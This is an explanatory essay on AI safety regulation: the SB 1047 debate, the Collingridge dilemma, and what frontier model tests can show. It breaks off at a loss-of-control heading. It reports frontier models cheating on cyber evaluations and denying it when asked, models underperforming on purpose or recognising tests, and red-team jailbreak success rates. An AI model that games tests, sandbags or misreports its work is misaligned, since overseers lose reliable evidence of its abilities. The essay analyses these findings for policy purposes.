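# Is AI safety science mature enough for strict laws, and can laws push companies to invest in it?

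## The dispute and the ideas behind it

AI safety science is the study of how to measure and reduce the dangers of AI systems. The field is young. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), researchers cannot yet reliably train a model to behave as its developers intend, explain why it gave a particular answer, or find dangerous abilities by testing it before release. The report is a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies.

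Governments have started to regulate the most capable AI systems although the science of AI safety is unfinished. People who agree on this still disagree about strict laws. Some think such laws are premature, because legislators who do not know which precautions work may require the wrong ones, and companies will then spend years complying with them. Others think laws are useful precisely because the science is unfinished. A company that must pay for damage, or must have a safety plan before it releases a product, has a reason to fund research that it would otherwise skip.

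Suppose a new kind of e-bike battery sometimes catches fire, and nobody knows which factory test would identify the dangerous ones. A town council could ban every battery that fails a certain heat test. If that test has little to do with the fires, manufacturers will design batteries that pass it and the fires will continue. Or the council could make manufacturers pay for fire damage. They would then want to know why the batteries burn and might hire engineers to find out, but they might also leave the town or change nothing and take the risk. Both camps can be right here, because one has in mind a law that requires a specific test and the other a law that makes companies pay for harm.

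Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has seen the first camp's problem at his own company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he writes that when Anthropic sets itself a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, unimportant items are very likely to take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. The figure seems to be a rough impression, and Anthropic is one of the companies that strict laws would bind. Still, a statute is much harder to rewrite than a company's own list, a worry Amodei also raises in his two public letters on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill.

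The other camp's main evidence is about incentives. Many harms from AI fall on people who never bought the product, such as the victims of fake intimate images, so the developer does not bear all of the harm. A developer that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival. Bengio and colleagues conclude that companies may have too little reason to invest in reducing harm, though they recommend no particular policy. They say legislators face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave the public exposed.

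### Frontier models and safety frameworks

The laws in dispute mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing computer code or operating a computer. Laws usually define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. This measure is convenient because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do. But it is crude, since it leaves out the computation a model does while answering, which developers now increase to make models more capable.

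Legislators worry most about catastrophic risk, the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, for example from an AI-assisted biological or cyber attack or from people losing control of an AI system. Developers respond with evaluations and mitigations. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. A mitigation is a measure that lowers a risk, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its outputs or securing its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

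A safety framework is a developer's written plan for how it will test its models for catastrophic risk and what it will do at each level of danger. Many of these plans are written as if-then commitments, such as restricting access to a model if tests suggest that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the frameworks differ in the risks they cover, where they set the danger levels and what happens when a model reaches one. SB 1047 used the term "safety and security protocol" for such a plan.

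### What a legislator can choose

"Strict law" can mean several things, and they differ in how much science they need.

A prescriptive rule, like the council's heat test, specifies the required measures or test results. It needs the most knowledge in advance, because the legislator has to choose a relevant test and a sensible passing score. One variant, the technology-forcing rule, sets a target that existing technology cannot meet, so that industry has to develop the means. The legislator doesn't need to know the solution, but someone must still be able to measure whether a product meets the target. In European law, the statute often states a general requirement and leaves the technical detail to standards bodies, which still have to settle it later in a harmonised standard. The law then presumes that a product that follows the standard meets the requirement.

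A process rule requires a company to have, publish or follow a safety process but lets the company decide what the process contains. The legislature can then rely on the company's knowledge, which is usually better than its own, but the company can write a plan that is easy to follow. Either kind of rule can come with pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or orders that apply before any damage has occurred.

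Disclosure duties require only that a company publish its framework or test results, or report serious incidents to the government. California, New York and Illinois have all built their frontier AI laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so these laws combine disclosure duties with process duties. Amodei's reason for starting with disclosure is that it produces evidence about the risks, which legislators can later use to write a better-targeted law. By itself, disclosure lowers risk only through the embarrassment or caution it causes.

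Liability applies after harm has occurred. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. The difference matters a great deal in a young field, because a court deciding what reasonable care means will find little settled practice to compare with. Some product laws also contain a state-of-the-art defence, which excuses a producer if the knowledge of the time could not have revealed or prevented the defect. This seems fair to the producer, but it also gives producers less reason to extend that knowledge. Economists have formally modelled how far liability leads companies to invest in research. Liability is also hard to apply in practice because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, harms from AI are hard to trace to a design choice, and responsibility is spread over the model's developer,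 the firms that build on it and the users.

Finally, a government can fund the research itself without compelling anyone. Taylor (2026) makes a case of this kind in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, arguing that the ability to check AI systems is falling behind what the systems can do, and that closing the gap requires public, standardised testing tools. Jake Taylor set up the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, and now runs the company Axiomatic AI. Public money does not solve the problem of access, though, because outsiders cannot examine the leading companies' models without the companies' permission.

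### The Collingridge dilemma

The argument over when to regulate a technology is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology at the University of Aston, gave it its standard form in 1980. He argued that early in a technology's development, society can still change its course easily but doesn't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. By then firms have invested in the technology, workers and customers have come to depend on it, and they resist rules that would disrupt it. His cases included nuclear power, air and water pollution, and the history of the car.

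People who call strict AI law premature tend to stress the half of the dilemma that deals with how little anyone can know about a technology early on, while their opponents stress how hard it is to change later. The dilemma also applies to laws. A statute is easiest to shape before it passes, when nobody has seen how it works in practice. Once it is in force, the firms and officials that have organised around it may defend it.

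Collingridge proposed ways to control technology despite the dilemma, including keeping several technical options open, making systems tolerant of error and preferring decisions that can be corrected. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they use these remedies. Applied to AI law, the remedies would favour rules that a regulator can revise quickly over either a rigid statute or a long wait during which one design takes over.

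Past regulation also gives some grounds for confidence. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, finds that the dilemma is real but often less severe than its strongest version. A new engine still emits familiar pollutants, so regulators can understand the danger without understanding the engine. In civil aviation and nuclear power, the risk of rare disasters is hard to calculate, but a small number of competent operators run the systems and engineers can build in layers of backup. The article counts technologies with diffuse, weakly defined capabilities among the hard cases, and general-purpose AI fits that description closely.

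AI looks more like aviation in that few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so regulators have few to control. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, weaken that advantage. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier.

### Five tests of a mature safety science

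Calling a science immature means little without a standard of maturity. Five tests seem reasonable, and AI safety currently does poorly on all of them, though worse on some than others.

*Valid measurements.* A measurement is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. The council's heat test is valid if the batteries that fail it are the ones that burn. Much AI testing relies on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed safety benchmarks and found that only 79, or 38%, tied their definitions to an established framework, regulation or social standard. Benchmarks also have gaps in coverage. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Researchers study those abilities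 in purpose-built experiments instead.

Test results should be reproducible, so that two laboratories testing the same battery get the same answer. In red-teaming, where people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses, the results vary with who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use. Benchmark scores also depend on design choices, according to *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026). The paper adds that governance frameworks, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, increasingly rely on evaluations but often don't specify what would make an evaluation valid for a given claim.

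A test can be sound in the laboratory and still be a poor predictor of real harm. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores nevertheless stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a law that relied on the scores would have treated the two groups alike.

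*Mitigations of known effect.* It should be possible to state roughly how much a safeguard lowers a risk. For AI, the available numbers are mostly counts of failures. The Singapore Consensus reports that one large competition produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI products. This shows that the safeguards can be broken, but not how many would-be criminals they stop, since safeguards that skilled attackers get past may still stop most people. Better incident reporting would help, and the lack of it is one reason there is so little evidence of how well safeguards work in the real world.

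One question is whether enough independent people are able to test AI models. A third-party audit is an assessment of a developer's safety work by an outside organisation. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model, and found that 68% were internal. Some of the outside evaluators took money from the developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the outside testing sector "relatively nascent". According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers also depend on access that companies grant voluntarily, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

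This last weakness is the one a law can most clearly fix, because a statute can give auditors access and create demand for their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information, so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework". California has begun to address the supply of auditors. In September 2026 its governor signed one law on standards for independent verification organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators, as Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

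Regulation can do some good even when the science behind it is imperfect. Regulators of nuclear power worked for decades with imperfect risk calculations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless and argues that the useful question is which claims a given test can support. That question helps a legislator more than asking whether "the science" is ready, because a test may be good enough to trigger a closer inspection but far too weak to certify a model as safe.

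### Proof, measurement and reduction

The word "immature" also conflates three questions: whether a risk is proven, whether anyone can measure it, and whether anyone can reduce it. The answers differ from one risk to the next.

AI-generated sexual abuse material is a proven harm, and the Singapore Consensus describes the science of child safety as comparatively mature. The field mainly lacks standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. The Singapore Consensus also describes many recent AI incidents as preventable with existing methods. For harms of this kind, the dispute's premise that the science is immature is partly false, and the case for waiting is weak because companies are not using methods that already exist.

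For biological weapons, by contrast, several developers could not rule out in 2025 that their new models would help a novice make one. Nobody had proved the danger and the measurements were inconclusive, but the companies added safeguards and released the models. The situation is nearly the reverse with attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, because testers can demonstrate the weakness thousands of times but no developer can reliably remove it. For loss of control, all three questions are largely open. The Singapore Consensus calls assessing that risk more a matter of prediction than an empirical science.

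Laws differ in which of the three questions they need answered. A numerical limit is useless without a good way to measure what it limits. A duty to install a particular safeguard requires evidence that the safeguard works, but not a precise estimate of the danger. Disclosure rules can take effect before any of the three questions is settled. Liability applies after harm has happened, when the risk has proved real but a court must still determine who caused the harm.

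Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 it was uncertain what form the risks would take, how to test for them and how to mitigate them. He now wants mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government power to block dangerous models because, he says, the risks have become undeniable, above all in cybersecurity. His reason answers whether the risks are real, but it does not establish that the tests are reliable enough to support a binding law. Bengio and colleagues had reported in February 2026 that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use.

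## California's SB 1047: the argument over the 2024 bill

In 2024 California's legislature tried to pass a binding law on frontier models while researchers were still inventing the tests it would rely on. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of the bill, SB 1047, in September 2023 and introduced it in February 2024. Both houses passed an amended version at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Because the bill never took effect, nobody knows how it would have changed companies' spending on safety research. Its drafters rewrote it several times, partly in response to the complaint that the science could not support it. Anthropic argued in writing that the immaturity of the science counted both for and against the law.

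### From proof of safety to reasonable care

The March 2024 version of the bill required something close to proof of safety. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, about ten times as many as the largest models of the time used, and any model of similar ability. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), this meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, even after outside experts had modified it. Hazardous capabilities included helping to make a weapon that causes mass casualties and doing $500 million of damage through cyberattacks. The developer had to certify its decision under penalty of perjury.

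The bill required a developer that could not make the determination to install safeguards, including a way to shut the model down, and to write a safety and security protocol. The developer would send the protocol to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, which would also issue guidance and standards.

The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that the bill required developers to decide whether a model was safe before training it, when they could not test a model that did not exist yet. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes this objection and largely accepts it. In June the committee dropped that rule and instead required every covered developer to write a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

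The committee also found that the drafters had little evidence to guide some of the numbers they chose. Under the June text, if a second company fine-tuned a model (trained the finished model further on new data), the original developer stayed responsible until that extra training reached 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the amount that made a model covered. Yet OpenAI had reported that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (pieces of words). Leaked figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning. It kept the threshold and gave the Frontier Model Division power to change it from 2027.

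The largest changes to the bill came on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. A court needs much less science to judge how a developer behaved than to judge what a model will do. The amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division and removed the penalty of perjury. The start-up investor Y Combinator had promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, but Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement.

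| | March 2024 | June 2024 | Final bill, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | As in June, with a $10 million floor for fine-tuned models |
| Standard | Exclude hazardous capability, or add safeguards | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Who receives the protocol | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | The public and the attorney general, with redactions |
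| Outside audits | Optional accreditation scheme | Certificate needed before release, from 2028 | Yearly audit from 2026, with a published report |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of development cost without labour, 30% for repeats | As in March | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeats, and only after harm or imminent risk |

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), still did more than require disclosure. It banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the attorney general seek an injunction (a court order to stop an activity) before any damage had occurred. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the state's guidance and its rules for auditors. Each year a senior officer of the company had to sign a statement assessing, among other things, the risk that following the protocol would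 not be enough to prevent a catastrophe, so the drafters evidently didn't assume that the protocols would work.

### Anthropic's July letter

Anthropic had asked for many of the August changes. In a letter of 23 July 2024 to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, the company offered to support the bill only if the legislature amended it. Anthropic agreed that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and it already had its own safety framework. Its main objection was to pre-harm enforcement. The bill then allowed the state to sue a developer for large penalties because its protocol fell below the required standard, even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic thought this might suit a mature industry but not AI safety, where "best practices are the subject of original scientific research".

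Anthropic cited its own experience. Its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months writing and refining the framework, yet they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch. The company argued that state officials who had never built a frontier model would probably do no better. It saw a substantial risk that the bill and the agencies would be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe.

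Anthropic had an obvious interest in avoiding penalties, but its account is believable, since few companies would volunteer that their flagship safety policy was unclear. But the account supports a narrower conclusion than the company drew. Anthropic found the ambiguities because it had written a plan and then had to use it, which is a good reason to require every developer to write a plan without dictating what the first one contains.

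The letter's best-known phrase, about "locking the industry in" to poor practices, comes from one of its smaller points. The bill called for precise testing procedures that outsiders could reproduce, and Anthropic wanted a looser standard because companies were still changing their methods quickly. But a field in which nobody can repeat anyone else's tests will stay immature. The August amendments were a reasonable compromise. Developers no longer had to specify their tests before training, but before release they had to record the tests they had used in enough detail for others to replicate them.

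Anthropic proposed to replace most pre-harm enforcement with deterrence. Each developer would have to publish a protocol, but the state would not prescribe or enforce its content. Before any harm, the state could act only against a company that failed to write, publish or implement its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened and a weakness in the protocol had materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if a criminal had misused the model.

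Holding developers responsible for their customers' misuse needs some defence, because courts do not usually blame a toolmaker for a customer's crime. Anthropic argued that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using a laptop to plan an attack, whereas developers can in principle train an AI system to refuse. This also answers a complaint that many opponents made about the bill. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) argued that no amendment could fix the bill because it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI objected on similar grounds. But if part of the protection against misuse must be built in during development, a law that punishes only misusers leaves out the party best placed to prevent it. It is less certain how well training can provide that protection, because testers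 often get past existing safeguards.

### How a protocol was supposed to pay for research

In Anthropic's letter to Newsom of 21 August 2024, Amodei wrote that the company thought the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. He described AI safety as a nascent field and therefore concluded that the state should not legislate too prescriptively too early, but also that there is value in pushing companies to develop the science of reducing risk, when they might otherwise spend only on making their systems more capable.

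The push would have worked roughly as follows:

1. Before training a covered model, the company writes a protocol. It has to identify tests for critical harms, describe its safeguards and say when it would shut the model down.
2. The company publishes the protocol, leaving out trade secrets and dangerous details. Rivals and researchers can now compare it with others, and the attorney general can ask for the full version.
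3. Suppose that someone later uses the model to attack a power grid and the attorney general sues.
4. The court has to decide whether the company took reasonable care. The bill told it to consider the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated and managed the risk.
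5. A company that expects this has a reason to find out in advance what its model can do and which safeguards work.

Whether the company does more research depends mainly on the fourth step. Comparison with rivals could strengthen or weaken the incentive to do research. If one developer publishes a better safeguard, the others look careless until they catch up, but if every developer does little, each can say that its protocol was as good as anyone's. The rigour of the company's own investigation is a better measure for encouraging research, because the company gets credit for its research even when nobody else is doing any. The bill made all these considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so a company could not know how much credit its research would earn.

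For a model that cost $100 million in computation, the maximum civil penalty for a first violation was $10 million, which is small compared with the $500 million of damage that could count as a critical harm. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and a large bill would have had to come from those. Communications of the ACM's *California's AI Act Vetoed* reports that supporters expected the law to "spur significant research", but neither of Anthropic's letters includes an estimate of how much, so evidence on that has to come from other industries.

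In August, Anthropic's two main remaining worries were the injunctions, which it thought could lead to overreach, and the audits. Auditors would check compliance with every duty in the bill, including the duty of reasonable care, under binding rules from a state agency. They would therefore have to judge each year whether a company was taking reasonable care, while the deterrence approach leaves that question to a court after harm has occurred. If the agency's rules were detailed, the audits could bring back the prescriptive approach. However, companies did not have to follow the auditors' recommendations, which limits this danger, and Anthropic thought that good rules could create a well-functioning audit profession.

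### The complaint that the science was not ready

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, argued most directly that AI safety science was too immature for the bill. In her letter to Wiener of 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she described the field as "still in its infancy". She argued that developers had no standardised evaluations to confirm with confidence that a system could cause a critical harm, and that the bill based liability on guidance nobody had written. Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, repeated the point to Newsom on 15 August, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Meta told legislators that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist", in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

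There was some basis for this. When Senator Scott Wiener announced the bill in February 2024, his office said it would help write into statute best practices from a federal consortium on AI measurement that had launched that day. The March text required developers to incorporate official guidance and industry best practice. But the duty was weaker by the time Lofgren wrote that firms would have to "adhere" to such guidance. In its July letter, Anthropic described it as a duty to "consider" guidance, and the final bill uses the same word.

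Wiener replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He pointed to a detailed draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and to the testing commitments that the companies had already made. He argued that the bill's requirements could develop with the field because it referred to outside standards instead of listing its own. He added that legislators who wait for completely clear standards will never legislate. "Never" is too strong, since standards in other industries eventually settled. But Lofgren asked for further study without saying what evidence would be enough.

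Employees of leading AI companies sided with Wiener. In a statement reported in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), they called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models can cause severe harm. This is compatible with what Lofgren wrote, because a company can run useful tests for dangerous abilities even without a conclusive standard test.

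The strength of her objection therefore depends on the provision. It was very strong against the positive safety determination, which no available test could have supported. It is fairly weak against the reasonable care standard, which requires a developer to make sensible use of the tests that exist. It has some force against the ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk", because somebody would have to decide how large the risk was.

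The amendments did not persuade Lofgren. On 19 August she and her House colleague Anna Eshoo wrote to the speaker of the State Assembly that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and that the bill lacked an evidentiary basis. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) welcomed the new duty to publish protocols and reports. To guard against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, they preferred federal controls on the physical materials and tools an attacker needs. Such controls make sense with or without AI and don't depend on evaluations of models, but they would not help against cyberattacks, which require little more than a computer.

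The US Chamber of Commerce also called the requirements "premature". Its letter of 22 August, the *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), gives few reasons that concern the science. The Chamber mostly warned that the bill would duplicate federal work and harm open-source models, on which small businesses rely. The worry about open models, which Lofgren shared, was serious because a developer that could be liable for what strangers do with its model has a reason not to release it. The worry about duplication was less convincing because the federal guidance that Anthropic expected from NIST was non-binding, so California would have been adding a legal duty where none existed.

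### Would there have been time to wait?

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made a different argument in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He accepted that dangerous models might arrive soon. His claim was that legislators could afford to wait for clearer evidence and would then write a better law, probably a federal one. Anyone who thought waiting too risky, he argued, had to believe three things together:

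- Models will jump from causing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
- Those models will be uncontrolled, because somebody releases them openly, a company guards them badly or a malicious group builds its own.
- Policymakers will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the first belief the most plausible and rejected the other two. Companies with closed models can watch for misuse and cut users off. Developers of open models, such as Meta, also test for dangerous abilities and would be unlikely to release a model they knew could cause a catastrophe. He also recalled how quickly governments had taken control of the economy in the pandemic.

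Later events support parts of this. The warnings about biological weapons came in 2025, soon after he wrote, but the developers added safeguards and no catastrophe followed. Open models are more worrying because they are at most about a year behind the frontier, so one with similar abilities may be released very soon after the first warning about a closed model.

Ball's third point is the most doubtful, because policymakers can care a great deal and still be slow. Wiener published his outline of SB 1047 in September 2023. If Newsom had signed the bill, the yearly audits would have begun in January 2026, and the main civil penalties would have applied only to violations from that month on. That is more than two years after the outline, even though the bill had a determined author and large majorities. Governments can move faster in an emergency, and Ball mentions the Defense Production Act,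 under which he thought the federal government could seize the leading companies' computers. But he wanted to wait so that the law would rest on evidence and fit the risk closely, and he writes that a government under threat tends to "lash out aggressively". A law passed under threat would probably fit the risk worse than SB 1047 did.

His best point may be about cost. Regulation is expensive, the evidence in 2024 was thin, and the bill would have applied to no model then available to the public. Supporters could answer that, because of this last fact, passing the bill early would have put little burden on companies, which would have had time to prepare. The *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that it set up no licensing regime.

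### Deterrence and catastrophes

Some supporters wanted the state to be able to act before harm occurred. The Senate committee's analysis quotes Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who wrote that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late". He was writing about when to pass a law, but his objection also holds for a law that mostly applies after a disaster.

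Deterrence works well for harms that are small and frequent, like the e-bike fires, because the manufacturer soon learns what they cost. With a catastrophe, the first claim may come after thousands of deaths, and the company may not have enough money to pay for the damage. The threat of a lawsuit will not lead a company to do much safety research if it thinks the chance of a catastrophe is tiny or expects to be bankrupt after one anyway.

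In its July letter, Anthropic saw an advantage in letting sceptics of catastrophic risk choose not to guard against it, "at their own peril". This is the weakest passage in the letter, because the danger would fall mostly on other people. The problem is more pressing because Anthropic wrote in its August letter that it expected serious misuse might be only one to three years away.

Besides deterrence, Anthropic's proposal let the state act against imminent catastrophic risks, and the final bill went further by keeping injunctions for any violation. Calvin notes that under existing California law, a court grants an injunction only where an act threatens irreparable injury. So the attorney general would have needed convincing evidence that a particular model was dangerous, which is hard to get without reliable ways to measure the danger. A court hearing a case after a disaster at least knows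 that the harm was real. Legal tools for preventing a catastrophe therefore need better tests than existed in 2024. Liability depends less on the science, but it is least reliable for the largest harms.

### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should act before a major catastrophe happens, and he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He objected that the bill selected models by cost and computation, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

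His point about size has some merit. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold every year, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum, so in this respect the bill did write an early guess into law. The Assembly committee had already noticed that if training became cheaper, dangerous models might fall below the minimum and legislators would have to act again. His preference for judging systems by where they are used is harder to apply to catastrophic risk, since a person looking for help with a weapon could use an ordinary chatbot.

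Supporters thought Newsom's veto message contradicted itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill's main effect would have been to make companies that spend $100 million on a model create, publish and follow safety protocols of their own choosing, which is close to what Newsom said he wanted. That describes the bill's core fairly but leaves out the audits, the injunctions and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor found the bill both too weak and too strong, and warned that nobody can enforce the companies' voluntary commitments.

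After the veto, Newsom convened experts to design a framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener then wrote a new bill, SB 53. Anthropic openly supported it in *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53* (2025), something it had never quite done for SB 1047.

Amodei also wrote in Anthropic's August letter that a prescriptive framework could make more sense once best practices were better established, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years". He gave aerospace and cars as examples of mature industries where such rules often work. His estimate pointed to between August 2026 and August 2027 at the earliest, and in 2026 he did call for mandatory testing. But his forecast depended on progress in the field as well as on time, and a legislator who wants to require particular test results still has to know how far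 the tests can be trusted.

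## What tests of frontier models can and cannot show

Tests of frontier models can show that a model can do something dangerous, but they are much worse at showing that it can't, or that it will behave well once people use it. For example, a model that fails to break into a test computer may lack the ability, but the testers may also have given it too few attempts or poor tools, or the model may have underperformed on purpose.

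Rare misbehaviour is also hard to rule out statistically. If a model behaves well in all of n independent test runs, the highest misbehaviour rate p that fits this result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n. So 300 clean runs support only the claim that the model misbehaves less than about once in 100 runs. To claim less than once in a million, testers need about 3 million clean runs that all resemble real use.

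### Cyber attack

The usual cyber evaluation is a capture-the-flag exercise. Testers hide secret text (the flag) on a target machine and give the model a fictional scenario and some tools. The model passes if it returns the flag. A computer can score this without human judgement, and the exercise resembles real hacking fairly closely, so cyber attack is probably the easiest catastrophic risk to measure.

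Even so, a model can return the flag without solving the task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 frontier models 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. The success rate without cheating was therefore 41.5% × (1 − 0.371), or 26.1%. Cheating inflated some models' results up to fivefold. Earlier audits had found much less cheating. NIST, which houses CAISI, found it in 0.3% of the logs from one cyber benchmark. That figure is a share of logs and the 37.1% is a share of passes, so they are not strictly comparable, but anyone who had read only the NIST audit would have thought cheating negligible.

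Instructions not to cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. The strictest version cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had similar results in July 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the institute tested cheated on cyber tasks, and most denied it when asked.

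How much this matters depends on how a law uses the score. If a high score triggers closer inspection, an inflated score leads to some unnecessary inspections, which is tolerable. But if officials compare scores to decide whether a new training method has made a model less dangerous, they could easily mistake a change in cheating for a change in skill.

### Biological weapons

Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon, so testers use substitutes. They can question the model about relevant biology, ask experts to judge its advice, or compare how novices do on harmless laboratory tasks with and without its help. The last method comes closest to a direct test, but it is slow, and harmless tasks leave out much of what an attacker would have to do.

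Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how a large developer now combines such methods. Its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes threat models (accounts of how an attack might happen), tests against Google's own danger levels, fixed question sets and testing by outsiders. Google also considers whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed.

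These methods can leave a developer unable to tell whether a model is dangerous or safe, as happened with several models in 2025. Adding safeguards anyway was reasonable, and a law could require developers to do the same without waiting for better tests.

Testers can measure the safeguards more directly. The security firm Gray Swan sends models known attacks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons and records how often the safeguards fail. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record launched in December 2026, covers 54 models. For biological weapons, safeguards failed in 2.9% of single attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

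Even a 2.9% failure rate would give an attacker about an even chance of at least one success in 24 attempts if attempts were independent, because the chance of the safeguards holding every time would be 0.971^24, or about 0.49. In practice attempts are not independent, and a developer may close the account of someone who keeps trying. A failure also doesn't show that the answer would have brought anyone closer to a working weapon. The test is therefore good for ranking safeguards but gives little evidence of how much they lower the risk of an attack.

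Gray Swan's public competition in November gives a rough idea of the share of people that safeguards stop. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to the models, and 2.8% of the messages got past the safeguards. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded. The share could be quite different among real criminals than among contestants. Failure rates ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least, so some developers are evidently using much weaker safeguards than the best available.

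Even a good test result for an open-weight model may not last, because users can modify the model. *We have no science of safe AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that current methods often suppress dangerous abilities without eliminating them.

### Loss of control and the 2026 testing incidents

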